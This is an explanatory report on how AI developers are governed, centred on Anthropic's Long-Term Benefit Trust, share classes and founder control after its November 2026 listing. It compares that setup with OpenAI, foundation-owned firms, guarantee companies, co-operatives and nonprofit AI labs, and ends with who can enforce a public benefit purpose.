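Because the trustees can't sell the trust's stock and gain nothing when Anthropic becomes more valuable, they have less reason than investors or staff to favour a profitable but risky release. According to early descriptions, they had a duty to make sure that the company combined profit with its mission. The OpenAI Foundation's directors can probably justify a decision that badly damages the business more easily than Anthropic's trustees can, because they serve only a charitable purpose.

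Anthropic phased in the trust's power, so that it would elect a minority of the board at first and a majority by September 2027. The trust was untested, and this arrangement gave the company some protection because the other directors could outvote the first directors it elected if they turned out to be poor choices.

Anthropic also included an override that allows a large enough majority of shareholders to change or end the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch". They consider Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, though they don't think it resolves the tension between profit and mission. Fortune (2026) presents the kill switch as the key difference. Anthropic's shareholders could use it against trustees who became careless or fanatical, while OpenAI's shareholders have no such power over the Foundation's directors.

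The same provision weakens the trust in the cases where outsiders most need it. Suppose the override takes 75% of the shares. The trust would survive if its directors blocked a product that holders of 60% of the shares wanted, but if they blocked one that would make nearly every shareholder much richer, the shareholders could abolish the trust and release the product. Trustees may therefore avoid such a confrontation, and outsiders would never learn that the override had influenced them.

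Some early critics worried that an activist investor could buy enough shares to help reach the threshold, replace the management with people who cared only about profit, and sell once the share price had risen. Amazon and Google looked like possible allies for such an investor because they owned so much of the company. One suggested remedy was to give each shareholder votes equal to the square root of the number of shares they held. A holder of a million shares would then have 1,000 votes, while a hundred employees with 10,000 shares each would have 10,000 votes between them. But a large investor could get around this rule by dividing its shares among many shell companies.

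### Who chooses the trustees, and what they can't do

The trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote. They must give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee, which also helps choose directors. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. The trust has five positions, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that one was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders.

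With four trustees in office, three of them can decide who joins. This keeps investors from putting their own candidates on the trust, but trustees who stopped doing the job well could go on appointing people like themselves. The short terms might help if the other trustees were willing to let a weak colleague's term lapse.

Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. Other trustees have included Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Kahn (2026) reported the most recent appointment, of Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs, a month before the listing. Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the trustees may be good at spotting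 conflicts of interest but would need outside help to judge whether a model is dangerous.

The trust can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit points out. It can only elect and remove certain directors, who would need a majority of the board to dismiss him. The trust also doesn't vote on ordinary shareholder business, and unlike the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, it can't halt the release of a model.

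Before the listing, the trust also had a right to advance notice of some important events. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis of the company's charter on the forum LessWrong, mentions two: a transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and a change in the ownership of most of the shares. Notice would give the trustees time to talk to their directors, or replace them, before the deal closed. Because notice is not a veto, it would help only if the trust's directors had the votes to stop the deal.

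### The November 2026 listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Buyers in the offering paid $83 a share, above the bankers' marketed range of $70 to $78. The seven co-founders sold 23.6 million of their own shares in the offering for nearly $2 billion. According to Anthropic (2026), the offering totalled 1,127 million shares, including 147 million that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. These extra shares raised the offering from $81.3 billion to about $93.5 billion.

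Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners bought another $26 billion of stock in a private sale at the same price. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after fees. The offer price valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, and the shares closed at $88.91 on their second day.

Some of this money had already been promised. Google's $10 billion purchase halved the $20 billion of financing that Anthropic could still request from it, and AMD's $2.5 billion counted towards a $5 billion commitment. Anthropic therefore got $12.5 billion sooner, and without having to meet the conditions attached to it, but can draw that much less later.

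The listing made Anthropic less dependent on investors' goodwill, because it now has enough cash to go some time without a new funding round. About $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, and the listing alone raised enough to cover that. But its commitments over a longer period come to roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Much of that money will have to come from sales or further fundraising, whoever holds the votes, and a board that wanted to delay an important product for a year would have to take this into account.

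### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's amended registration statement of 2 November 2026 describes the company's structure as "novel". Anthropic has one class of stock for public investors and four others that separate votes from profits in different ways.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share on general matters | Yes |
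| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the trust's directors | None |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of all votes on general matters | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

Class N shares remove most of the earlier worry about Amazon and Google. According to Zinner, the two companies held 14.6% and 13.4% just after the offering, so together they own more than a quarter of the company without a vote on general matters. A Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its holder sells it to an unrelated buyer. This divides the Class A holders' part of the vote among more people but doesn't reduce the founders' 50.1%.

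Business partners can still use their contracts to influence Anthropic. Suppliers have rights that determine when Anthropic can draw financing, which delivery milestones release a payment, and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner notes that the existence of these rights is not evidence that any supplier has pressured Anthropic.

### The founders' company

The founders' majority was new. Before the listing, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power. They now have it through Founder LLC, which holds the single Class F share.

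Founder LLC controls 50.1% of the general vote. Each of the seven founders still in it has one vote on how to use that share, and a majority decides, so any four can direct it. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, would need two of the other five to agree with them. This spreads power more widely than at SpaceX, where Musk alone has voting control, although the seven left OpenAI together and have stayed united since.

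The founders could win a vote on a general matter even if every other shareholder opposed them, though they own only a little under a tenth of the company at the valuation in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The holdings listed there total about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some stock options and, in Dario Amodei's case, shares that he votes on behalf of others.

A founder can lose their membership in Founder LLC by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares, or giving the others "cause" to remove them. The Class F share starts to lapse when two or fewer founders or their successors remain. Control could become very concentrated before then. If only three members were left, any two could direct a majority of the general vote.

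### What happened to the shareholder override

The trust can still be overruled after the listing, but by different people than before. According to thezvi's reading of the registration statement, the founders and employees can overrule it if they act together.

The employees' part in the override probably comes from their Class E shares, which vote only on certain special matters. The founders' 50.1% evidently isn't enough, since they also need the employees. The override must therefore require either more than a bare majority or the employees' separate approval. Either way, public investors probably can't use it against the founders' wishes, because they have less than half of the general vote.

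The override's requirements were harder to find out before the listing. The charter that loops analysed in October 2026 had no provision for other shareholders to overrule the trust. It allowed the trust's special stock to become ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several share classes agreed. loops presumed that the real override was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Outsiders therefore couldn't check the terms that applied when Fried and Reiter praised the kill switch.

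Moving the override from investors to founders and employees makes it much harder for an activist to use. It also gives the override to people who would gain less personally from a higher share price, because the founders have pledged most of their stock to charity and employees receive Class E votes largely in proportion to what they pledge. But the founders run Anthropic and the employees build its models, so the people who can overrule the trust are the ones whose decisions it is supposed to oversee.

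OpenAI's crisis in 2023 suggests how this could work. Altman had enough support among the staff to meet almost any voting threshold. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to get their way, while Anthropic employees who agreed with the founders might only have to vote. But if staff thought the founders were being reckless, they could refuse to vote with them, and the trust would keep its powers.

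The registration statement also allows the trust's Class T stock to end or pass to someone else. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard, quotes the company's reason as being to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose. But those provisions are loose, as the earlier example of delaying a model showed, and without the trust there would be no independent body to choose directors who took them seriously.

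### The seven board seats

The cover page of the registration statement says that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. The word "generally" allows for an exception that concerns one of the seven seats.

Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes who chooses Anthropic's seven directors. The trust alone elects three. Shareholders elect another three, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, in a general vote where the founders hold a majority. The trust nominates the seventh director, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

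Daniela Amodei sits on that committee because of an exemption in Nasdaq's rules. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the board. The trust's power over the board qualifies Anthropic for this exemption, which lets a founder sit on the committee that can reject the trust's choice for the deciding seat. Anthropic doesn't use the exemption for its audit and pay committees, which have only independent directors.

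Suppose a new model is nearly ready and the board votes on whether to delay it for more safety tests. In the table, the three directors on each side vote together.

| Situation | Votes for and against delay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides want the delay | At least 6 for | Delay |
| Only the trust's directors want it, and the seventh director agrees with them | 4 to 3 | Delay |
| Only the trust's directors want it, and the seventh director sides with the founders | 3 to 4 | Release |
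| Only the trust's directors want it, and the seventh seat is empty | 3 to 3 | Release, because a tied motion fails |

The trust and the founders together choose the whole board, and the founders decide every general vote, so no other shareholder can stop them when they agree. If both misjudge the same risk, the structure gives nobody else a way to correct them.

When they disagree, the seventh director decides. The trust can replace its own three directors if they vote against its wishes, but it can't be sure of a fourth vote. It also can't easily remove a seventh director who keeps siding with the founders, because the committee must consent to the removal too. The committee can't install a director of its own, because only the trust can nominate one. The seventh director is therefore most likely to be someone both sides find acceptable.

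An empty board seat usually helps the founders. Executives can release a model unless the board stops them, and the trust's three directors can't stop them with a tied vote. But a tie is enough to block a proposal that needs the board's approval, so the trust's three directors could block a merger that the founders support.

Before the listing, the charter allowed the chief executive to break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. If the new charter keeps this rule, the founders would win the votes on both the release and the merger whenever the seventh seat was empty.

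The rule would also affect whom the committee accepts. Suppose a candidate for the seventh seat would side with the trust in six disputes out of ten. With the seat empty and the chief executive breaking ties, the trust would win none of the ten, so the founders would do better to refuse the candidate. The trust would gain even by nominating somebody who sided with it in only one. Both sides might behave more generously than this, and directors on the committee have a legal duty not to refuse a candidate in bad faith. But the founders would have the stronger position, because they would win these disputes for as long as the seat stayed empty.

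Dismissing the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would take four votes if all seven directors voted. The trust's three directors would need the vote of either the seventh director or a director the founders had helped elect. With the seventh seat empty, a tied vote would leave Amodei in his job, even if his conflict of interest kept him from breaking the tie. The trust would therefore find it hard to remove him as abruptly as OpenAI's board removed its chief executive in 2023.

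The example assumes that directors always vote with whoever elected them, but directors owe their duties to the company and can change their minds. The trust's appointees include Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, neither of whom depends on Anthropic for a career. One of them might side with the founders because they have the better argument. But a guardian has to work when the two sides can't persuade each other, and then the trust controls three of the seven votes.

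### After the founders leave

The founders' majority is supposed to end eventually. Once their special share lapses, Class A shareholders will decide the general vote without them, and the trust will probably become the most powerful body in the company. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, though he doubts this will happen before the very powerful AI that the company anticipates arrives. If he is right about the timing, the founders will make the decisions that matter most to outsiders before the trust takes over.

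At that point the board will also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. Companies once used this arrangement, called a staggered board, to slow hostile takeovers. If the directors whom ordinary shareholders elect were spread evenly over the three groups, an investor who won every general vote would need about three years to replace them all, and the trust's directors would still be in place.

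Most large American companies have given up staggered boards, because annual elections make directors respond faster to shareholders. For a company with a mission guardian, slowing that response is part of the purpose, but shareholders would also have to wait to replace directors who were simply bad at the job.

### Protection from investors, dependence on founders

The first argument for this structure is that it limits investors' power. A bidder for Anthropic has to win over the founders, and Anthropic warns shareholders in its prospectus that the structure could make an unwanted merger or removing directors harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. Public shareholders can't force a change of strategy after a bad quarter, and no investor can weaken the founders' vote by getting the company to issue more stock.

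A high price could still tempt the founders. If a bidder offered a third more than the listing price for the whole company, their shares would gain about $47 billion. Even after giving away 80%, as they have promised, they would keep about $9 billion of that gain, or more than $1 billion each. The pledge reduces the temptation, but the mission's main protection from such a bid is the founders' belief in it.

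The filing also calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They know the technology, and they have worked together for longer than Anthropic has existed. Part-time trustees would struggle to match their knowledge. An arrangement that gives both the founders and the trust real power may also be more stable than OpenAI's in 2023, which gave a few directors full legal control.

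But the structure protects Anthropic from investors much better than it protects outsiders from the founders. The founders set the company's strategy, own stock that gains value if it succeeds, and hold most of the general vote. They also have strong influence over the seventh board seat and, with the employees, can overrule the trust. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic to account on AI safety only up to a point. If the founders gradually persuaded themselves that whatever helped Anthropic grow also served humanity, the trust could object and its directors could vote against them, but that might not change the outcome.

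Critics also think the trust has been slow to use its power. It gained its majority on 14 April 2026, 17 months before the deadline, when it appointed Narasimhan. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, agrees only with qualifications that the trust really elects most of the board. The majority ended about a month later, in May, when Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned. His seat was still empty in early October. During those months the trust's appointees held three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive could break ties.

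The delay may have innocent explanations. loops presumes that Kreps left because of a conflict of interest, which the trust couldn't have prevented, and good directors for a company of this size are hard to find. A hasty, poor appointment could have done more damage than a vacancy. Nothing suggests that an important vote was tied during those months. Still, the trust's main power is filling board seats, and it left one of its four seats empty while Anthropic prepared the largest stock market listing in history and a new voting structure that would favour the founders.

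The secrecy about the trust's terms is harder to defend. Anthropic announced the trust and its override in 2023, but in October 2026 outsiders still couldn't read the trust agreement, or a separate voting agreement that might limit the trust's choice of directors. Companies often keep agreements with investors private, but the trust agreement was supposed to reassure the public. People who joined Anthropic because of its safeguards, or trusted its models more because of them, couldn't check how many votes it would take to remove those safeguards.

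## Foundation ownership, guarantee companies and co-operatives

Anthropic's founders kept control when the company went public, whereas the founder of a foundation-owned company usually donates a controlling stake to the foundation and writes its charter. The donation is irrevocable, so neither the founder nor any heirs can take the shares back and sell them.

Steen Thomsen (2018), in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, estimates that foundation-owned companies account for 70% of the value of Denmark's stock market and half of the country's research and development. In an article for Carlsbergfondet, the foundation that controls the brewer Carlsberg, Thomsen very roughly estimates that there are 4,300 such companies worldwide, or 0.002% of all companies.

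Since 1969, American tax rules have discouraged foundation ownership. With some exceptions, they penalise a private foundation that together with its insiders holds more than 20% of a company's voting stock. The penalty starts at 10% of the value of the excess shares and rises to 200% if the foundation keeps them. The limit doesn't apply to public charities, the tax category in which OpenAI's nonprofit has filed. Congress feared that a foundation's managers would become absorbed in the business and neglect their charitable work. This worry makes less sense when the business is an AI developer, because supervising it may be the foundation's most useful charitable work.

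### Novo Nordisk, Bosch and Patagonia

These three companies separate votes from profits in different ways.

| Company | Who holds the votes? | Who receives the profits? | Are there outside investors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk (Danish, medicines) | Mainly the Novo Nordisk Foundation | All shareholders; the foundation owns a little over a quarter of the stock | Yes |
| Bosch (German, engineering) | Mainly a separate management company | Almost entirely a charitable foundation | No |
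| Patagonia (American, clothing) | A trust | A nonprofit that spends the money on the environment | No |

Novo Nordisk can raise money from the public because the foundation's shares carry more votes than investors' shares. Sweden's Wallenberg foundations control the investment company Investor AB in a similar way, holding more than half of the votes with 23% of the capital. Thomsen wrote in 2018 that large investors had for decades refused to buy new shares with weak voting rights. Buyers of Anthropic's stock in November 2026 evidently accepted them, so this may not be much of an obstacle for an AI developer that investors are keen to own.

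Bosch and Patagonia have to grow from their own profits or borrow. At Bosch, the money goes to a foundation that doesn't vote, while a separate body with almost no claim on the money holds the votes. Neither can both push through a risky product and collect the proceeds. Thomsen attributes this arrangement to tax rules, because the state where Bosch is based gave an exemption only to foundations that stayed out of management.

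A foundation's board usually chooses its own successors, though sometimes an outside body, such as a scientific academy, appoints some of its members. The foundation then chooses the company's directors, together with any minority investors. Thomsen reports that foundations with self-appointed boards did no worse financially than those with outside appointments, and possibly better. This is mildly reassuring about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose guardians also choose their own successors, but the finding covers only financial performance.

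In late 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced the company's chair and most of its independent directors after a steep fall in the share price. The foundation thought, as ordinary shareholders would have, that the old board had reacted too slowly to changes in the American market for weight-loss drugs.

Fried and Reiter think this is typical. They divide companies with a mission-driven owner into those that have no outside investors, such as Bosch, Patagonia and Mozilla, and those whose mission fits well with profit, such as Novo Nordisk and the chocolate maker Hershey. The owners in both groups have little reason to sacrifice investors' money. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with a sharp conflict between guardian and investors built in from the start: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

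Most of the Danish foundations' charters combine a charitable goal with the goal of preserving and developing the company, so a foundation that let its company collapse would usually defeat its own purpose. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, could argue in 2023 that destroying the company was consistent with their mission. The success of Danish foundation-owned companies is therefore weak evidence about a guardian whose job may be to stop the company from selling its best product.

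### What the studies found

The evidence doesn't show high agency costs at foundation-owned companies, even though no bidder can take them over and replace their managers.

*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compares 394 Danish foundation-owned companies with about 50,000 other Danish limited companies from 2003 to 2012. It estimates that 30% of foundation-owned companies survive past the age of 40, against 10% of the others.

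Much of this gap could exist even if foundations did nothing to help companies survive. Founders typically set up a foundation late in life or in their wills, when the company may be about 30 years old. Suppose 1,000 companies start in the same year, 800 fail within 30 years, and the founders of 20 survivors then create foundations. All 20 foundation-owned companies have lasted 30 years, but they did so before they had foundations.

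Thomsen and colleagues recognise this problem, and they also compared companies that had reached the age of 30. By the age of 60, about 80% of the ordinary companies in this group had gone, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones. This is a fairer comparison, but founders may still choose foundations for their strongest companies. The study also counts a takeover, like a bankruptcy, as the end of a company, so some of the difference reflects foundations' reluctance to sell. That reluctance helps protect a company's mission but doesn't make it a better business. When the researchers compared closures and takeovers at foundation-owned and family-owned companies, they found no statistically significant difference.

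The study offers little evidence that foundations tolerate bad managers. Managers left foundation-owned companies less often overall, once the researchers adjusted for the number of managers. But a year of losses led to more departures there than at family companies, perhaps because families are reluctant to dismiss relatives.

*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025), a working paper, is the broadest study of profitability. It used data from 2001 to 2020 to compare 97 foundation-controlled listed companies around the world with 199 family-owned or investor-owned listed companies of similar size in the same industries. The foundation-owned companies earned an average of 12.1% a year on their assets, before interest, tax and depreciation, compared with 10% for the others. They also spent more on buildings and equipment each year, by about 1.1% of their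 assets. Average spending across the whole sample was 7.6% of assets.

Here too, founders may have picked companies that were going to do well anyway. Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and no founder can see that far ahead. But a company that failed after ten years, or whose foundation sold out, would have stopped being foundation-owned long before 2001, so the 44-year average describes foundations that lasted and can't show how many didn't.

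Several foundations that control companies of this kind, including the Carlsberg Foundation, paid for the research, and one of its two authors has received money from the Novo Nordisk Foundation. That doesn't make the results wrong, but it would be good for researchers with other funding to confirm them.

Other findings are less favourable to foundation ownership. According to Thomsen's review, a study of all Danish foundation-owned companies from 2000 to 2012, including small unlisted ones, found that they had lower returns on assets than other companies. The large ones did better than their competitors, but the small ones did worse. In Germany, companies' share prices rose when their foundation owners announced they were reducing their stakes, which suggests that investors expected the companies to be worth more with less foundation control.

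The most informative study tracked Danish companies before and after they switched to foundation ownership and compared them with similar companies that didn't switch. It found no significant effect on performance. Together, the studies provide good evidence that foundation ownership doesn't ruin a business, but much weaker evidence that it improves one.

AI developers should worry more about slow growth. Sales at Danish foundation-owned companies rose by 4.8% a year from 2000 to 2012, against 6.7% at other companies. Over twelve years, that adds up to about 76%, against 118%. Foundations don't like to borrow or to issue shares that dilute their control, so their companies make fewer acquisitions. Thomsen and colleagues also found that the Danish companies scored lower than other large companies on an index of long-term investment, though the data on research spending were poor. They think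 foundation ownership suits a company that can fund much of its expansion from its own cash flow. Anthropic isn't such a company yet, since it may have to raise more money to meet its computing commitments.

Nearly all of this research measures how the business performed, not whether it served its purpose. *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025) comes closer, finding that listed foundation-owned companies scored higher on environmental and social measures than companies of similar size in the same industries, and committed to larger emissions cuts after the Paris climate agreement. Such scores depend partly on what companies choose to report, and they don't show whether a foundation would give up a major product to protect strangers.

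### Companies limited by guarantee

A company limited by guarantee has members but no shareholders, so it has no shares that could rise in value or that a bidder could buy. Each member promises to pay a small fixed sum if the company fails, and the members normally elect the directors. In Britain, many charities and clubs use this form, but a guarantee company can also run a large business.

Adrian Tate and Christian Stadler proposed the guarantee company for AI in an article for Warwick Business School, published shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed and reinstated Altman. They argue that people with a commercial interest can most easily gain influence over a company through its shareholders, so a company without shareholders is harder to manipulate. Their examples are the health insurer BUPA and n2 Group, which owns a library of mathematical software used by banks and aircraft makers.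 They credit the library's reliability partly to the independence that comes from this structure. Tate runs the business that makes the library, so he had an interest in the argument.

If a company had 50 members, a supplier that won over 26 of them could probably still choose the board without buying any shares. Tate and Stadler suggest admitting only members with experience of governance or a record of community work. But if the directors decide who meets that test, they are choosing the people who will elect them.

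The proposal doesn't explain how a guarantee company would pay for advanced AI, although Tate and Stadler expect the investment to come from the private sector. Such a company can keep its profits, accept grants and borrow. An insurer like BUPA manages well on these terms because customers pay premiums before it pays their claims, but an AI developer has to pay for computing power before it has a model to sell. If Anthropic had borrowed the $81.3 billion it raised in its share sale, at a hypothetical 6% interest rate, it would owe about $4.9 billion a year in interest, whether or not its next model succeeded.

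A guarantee company cannot sell shares itself, but it could set up a subsidiary that does, much as OpenAI's nonprofit did in 2019. It would then face similar pressure from investors, staff and suppliers.

### DeepMind's attempt to become independent of Google

DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent years seeking a more independent legal structure for its research. According to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, the Wall Street Journal reported on 21 May 2021 that Google had called off the talks and that DeepMind had told its staff in late April.

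DeepMind's managers had suggested several options, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure that nonprofits use (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*). In Britain, the latter could well have meant a company limited by guarantee. Instead, DeepMind got review by an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives. In April 2023, Google merged the laboratory with its own AI research group, Google Brain, which tied it more closely to the parent company.

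DeepMind's managers were in a weak bargaining position because Google already owned the company. They were asking Google to give up control of research it had paid for, and presumably to keep funding it. Founders have much more bargaining power before they sell. OpenAI's nonprofit existed before its investors arrived, so they had to accept its control or not invest, at least at first.

Independence might not have changed DeepMind's behaviour much either. If it had continued to rely on Google for money and computers, Google would have had the same kind of leverage over it that Microsoft had over OpenAI. But a separate company could have looked for another supplier, and its directors wouldn't have owed their jobs to Google.

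### Co-operatives and public ownership

A co-operative belongs to its members, such as its workers or customers, who normally have one vote each no matter how much money they put in. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) see co-operatives as part of the answer to AI's risks. They argue that developers competing for growth and profit will build AI that serves growth and profit, however well researchers understand how to control it. They want the main AI laboratories to become not-for-profit organisations under collective ownership.

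A workers' co-operative would give control of an AI developer to people who know its technology well, but they aren't the people most at risk from it. OpenAI's staff sided almost unanimously with Altman in 2023, when many of them were about to sell shares. Members of a not-for-profit co-operative would have no shares to sell, which removes one motive to side with management, but their salaries and careers would still depend on the company's success.

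A company can do well without shareholders. Thomsen describes a study by Bøhren and Josefsen of Norwegian savings banks that had no owners and whose boards answered to depositors and other groups. From 1985 to 2002, these banks earned 0.88% a year on their assets, compared with 0.32% at commercial banks with shareholders. They did especially well in Norway's banking crisis because they had taken fewer financial risks. Such caution would be welcome in an AI developer. But the savings banks got most of their money from their depositors, and the members of an AI co-operative could hardly supply tens of billions of dollars.

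O'Neill and colleagues think co-operatives are limited because everyone has a stake in advanced AI, including people who will never work for a developer. They therefore think there is also a strong case for nationalising AI development, or for an international institution modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states jointly fund and govern. Governments can raise enough money, but CERN costs somewhat over a billion Swiss francs a year, a small fraction of Anthropic's commitments for a single year.

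A cheaper possibility is for the public to hold a single share whose vote decides certain questions, while private investors provide the capital. Governments have used a version of this, called a golden share, to keep a veto over companies they consider important. The United States took one in U.S. Steel in 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company.

At Anthropic, a decisive share could carry the right to fill the seventh board seat. A director who answered to the public would then settle disputes between the trust's directors and those elected by shareholders, and the founders couldn't keep the seat empty. The company could still sell stock, though investors might pay less for it.

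Who held the share would matter a great deal. A government that wanted AI for its armed forces might use the deciding vote to speed up a dangerous project, and a new government might use it differently from the one before. An independent public body would be steadier, but it would need people who understood the technology and had no financial interest in it. Anthropic's trust, which had similar requirements, had trouble filling a single vacancy.

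### AI laboratories that remain nonprofit

Some nonprofits build AI without selling shares, on far smaller budgets. One is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in Seattle in 2014. It publishes its OLMo language models together with their training data and code, which the largest developers keep private. Researchers can therefore trace a model's behaviour back to its training data, which is hard to do with ChatGPT or Claude.

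In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia promised $152 million over five years for an Ai2-led project to build open models for scientists. This was a large award for a nonprofit laboratory, though it isn't Ai2's whole budget. It comes to about $30 million a year, which Anthropic would spend in under four hours at the rate implied by its commitments for the year after September 2026.

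EleutherAI has achieved a lot with fewer resources. It began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord, released some of the largest open language models of their time, and became a nonprofit institute in 2023. It also maintains free software that many other laboratories use to test their models. Such work helps outsiders check developers' claims, even if EleutherAI never builds a model as capable as theirs.

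Mozilla is closer to a social enterprise, because its foundation owns a trading company that makes the Firefox web browser. In 2023, Mozilla committed $30 million to a new company, Mozilla.ai, to develop trustworthy open-source AI. Mozilla has no outside investors, but most of its income has come from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine. Although Google has no vote on Mozilla's board, Mozilla would have to cut its work drastically if Google stopped paying.

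A nonprofit also still has to decide what is safe to release. Ai2 and EleutherAI publish their models so that anyone can study them, but anyone can also remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. For today's small nonprofit models, the benefits to research probably outweigh this risk. If a nonprofit had the money to build the most capable systems, its directors would face the same decision about release as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. They would be under less financial pressure to release, but a strong belief in openness might push them the same way.

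## Who can enforce the purpose

An AI developer's directors may neglect the purpose they promised to serve, whichever legal form the company takes. To challenge them, a person needs a legal right to object, evidence, and a remedy that would change what the company does. Most people who might want to challenge them lack at least one of these.

### Shareholders

In Delaware, only shareholders can sue over a public benefit corporation's failure to balance profit and purpose. Under Section 367 of the Delaware Code, they must own at least 2% of the outstanding shares, individually or together, on the day they file. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. In a listed company worth more than $100 million, $2 million is therefore enough.

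Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) values the company at about $1.3 trillion at that price, counting only outstanding shares. At the same price, 20,583 shares were worth $2 million.

| Company | Value of 2% of the shares | Stake needed to sue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic just before listing, at the offer price | Roughly $20 billion | Roughly $20 billion |
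| Anthropic after its first day of trading | $26 billion | $2 million |
| OpenAI Group, unlisted, at the $1.25 trillion valuation it was seeking | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| A hypothetical listed company worth $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |

The listing therefore cut the stake needed to sue Anthropic's directors about ten-thousandfold. A thousand people with $2,000 of stock each could now sue together, and an employee with $2 million of stock could sue alone. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that the offering made thousands of employees millionaires. Employees might be the best-informed plaintiffs, because some know what the directors were told about a model before its release. But they would be suing their own company's directors over a decision that may have made the employees richer.

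The Delaware Code's *§ 367 Derivative suits* (2019) required the minimum stake only for derivative suits, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. The 2020 amendments extended the requirement to every suit over the balancing duty. Shareholders who bring a derivative suit must also have owned stock when the directors made the decision, so an activist can't buy $2 million of shares after a dangerous release and then sue over it.

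Shareholders can use the company's periodic statement on its public benefit as evidence. Delaware also lets shareholders with a proper reason inspect certain records, such as board minutes. It is harder to prove that the directors were uninformed or had a conflict of interest, or that no sensible person would have approved the decision.

A shareholder who proved this would still be unlikely to win damages from directors who had no conflict of interest. The more realistic remedy is a court order that stops the decision or makes the board reconsider it properly. If the directors had released a model without looking at its test results, the court might make them read the results, but they could then decide to release it anyway.

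No shareholder appears to have won a suit of this kind since Delaware created the form in 2013. That may be weak evidence of how well directors have behaved. Most public benefit corporations are small private companies, where the people with 2% of the stock are usually founders and early investors who can settle a disagreement without going to court. A plaintiff would also have to pay lawyers for a result that mostly benefits other people.

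The right to sue can also work against the purpose. Shareholders' returns are part of what the board must balance, so an investment fund with $2 million of Anthropic stock could sue because the board had delayed a profitable model for too long. The law would protect the directors as strongly as it would if they were sued for neglecting the purpose. But the fund has a financial reason to sue, which a shareholder who wants more safety testing usually lacks.

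### People outside the company

The people the purpose is meant to benefit can't sue under the statute, because directors owe them no duty under it. They can sue over their own injuries, as they could sue any company. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI faces several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths through self-harm or violence. The families don't need to prove anything about OpenAI's mission, and a court would apply the same law to Meta. If they win, they mainly get compensation for a death that has already happened. A person who is only at risk from a model usually has no claim.

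### State attorneys general

A charity's beneficiaries are usually too numerous and too vaguely defined to sue, so a state attorney general acts for them. The attorney general can demand documents and ask a court to block a transaction, remove directors or recover misused assets.

These powers apply to OpenAI through its Foundation, and the 2025 memorandum with California adds specific terms. Aguilar and Bracy, whose coalition had asked for public records, report that the California attorney general's office confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, which is not a finding of wrongdoing. No official could use charity law to investigate whether Anthropic is serving its mission, because no charity controls Anthropic.

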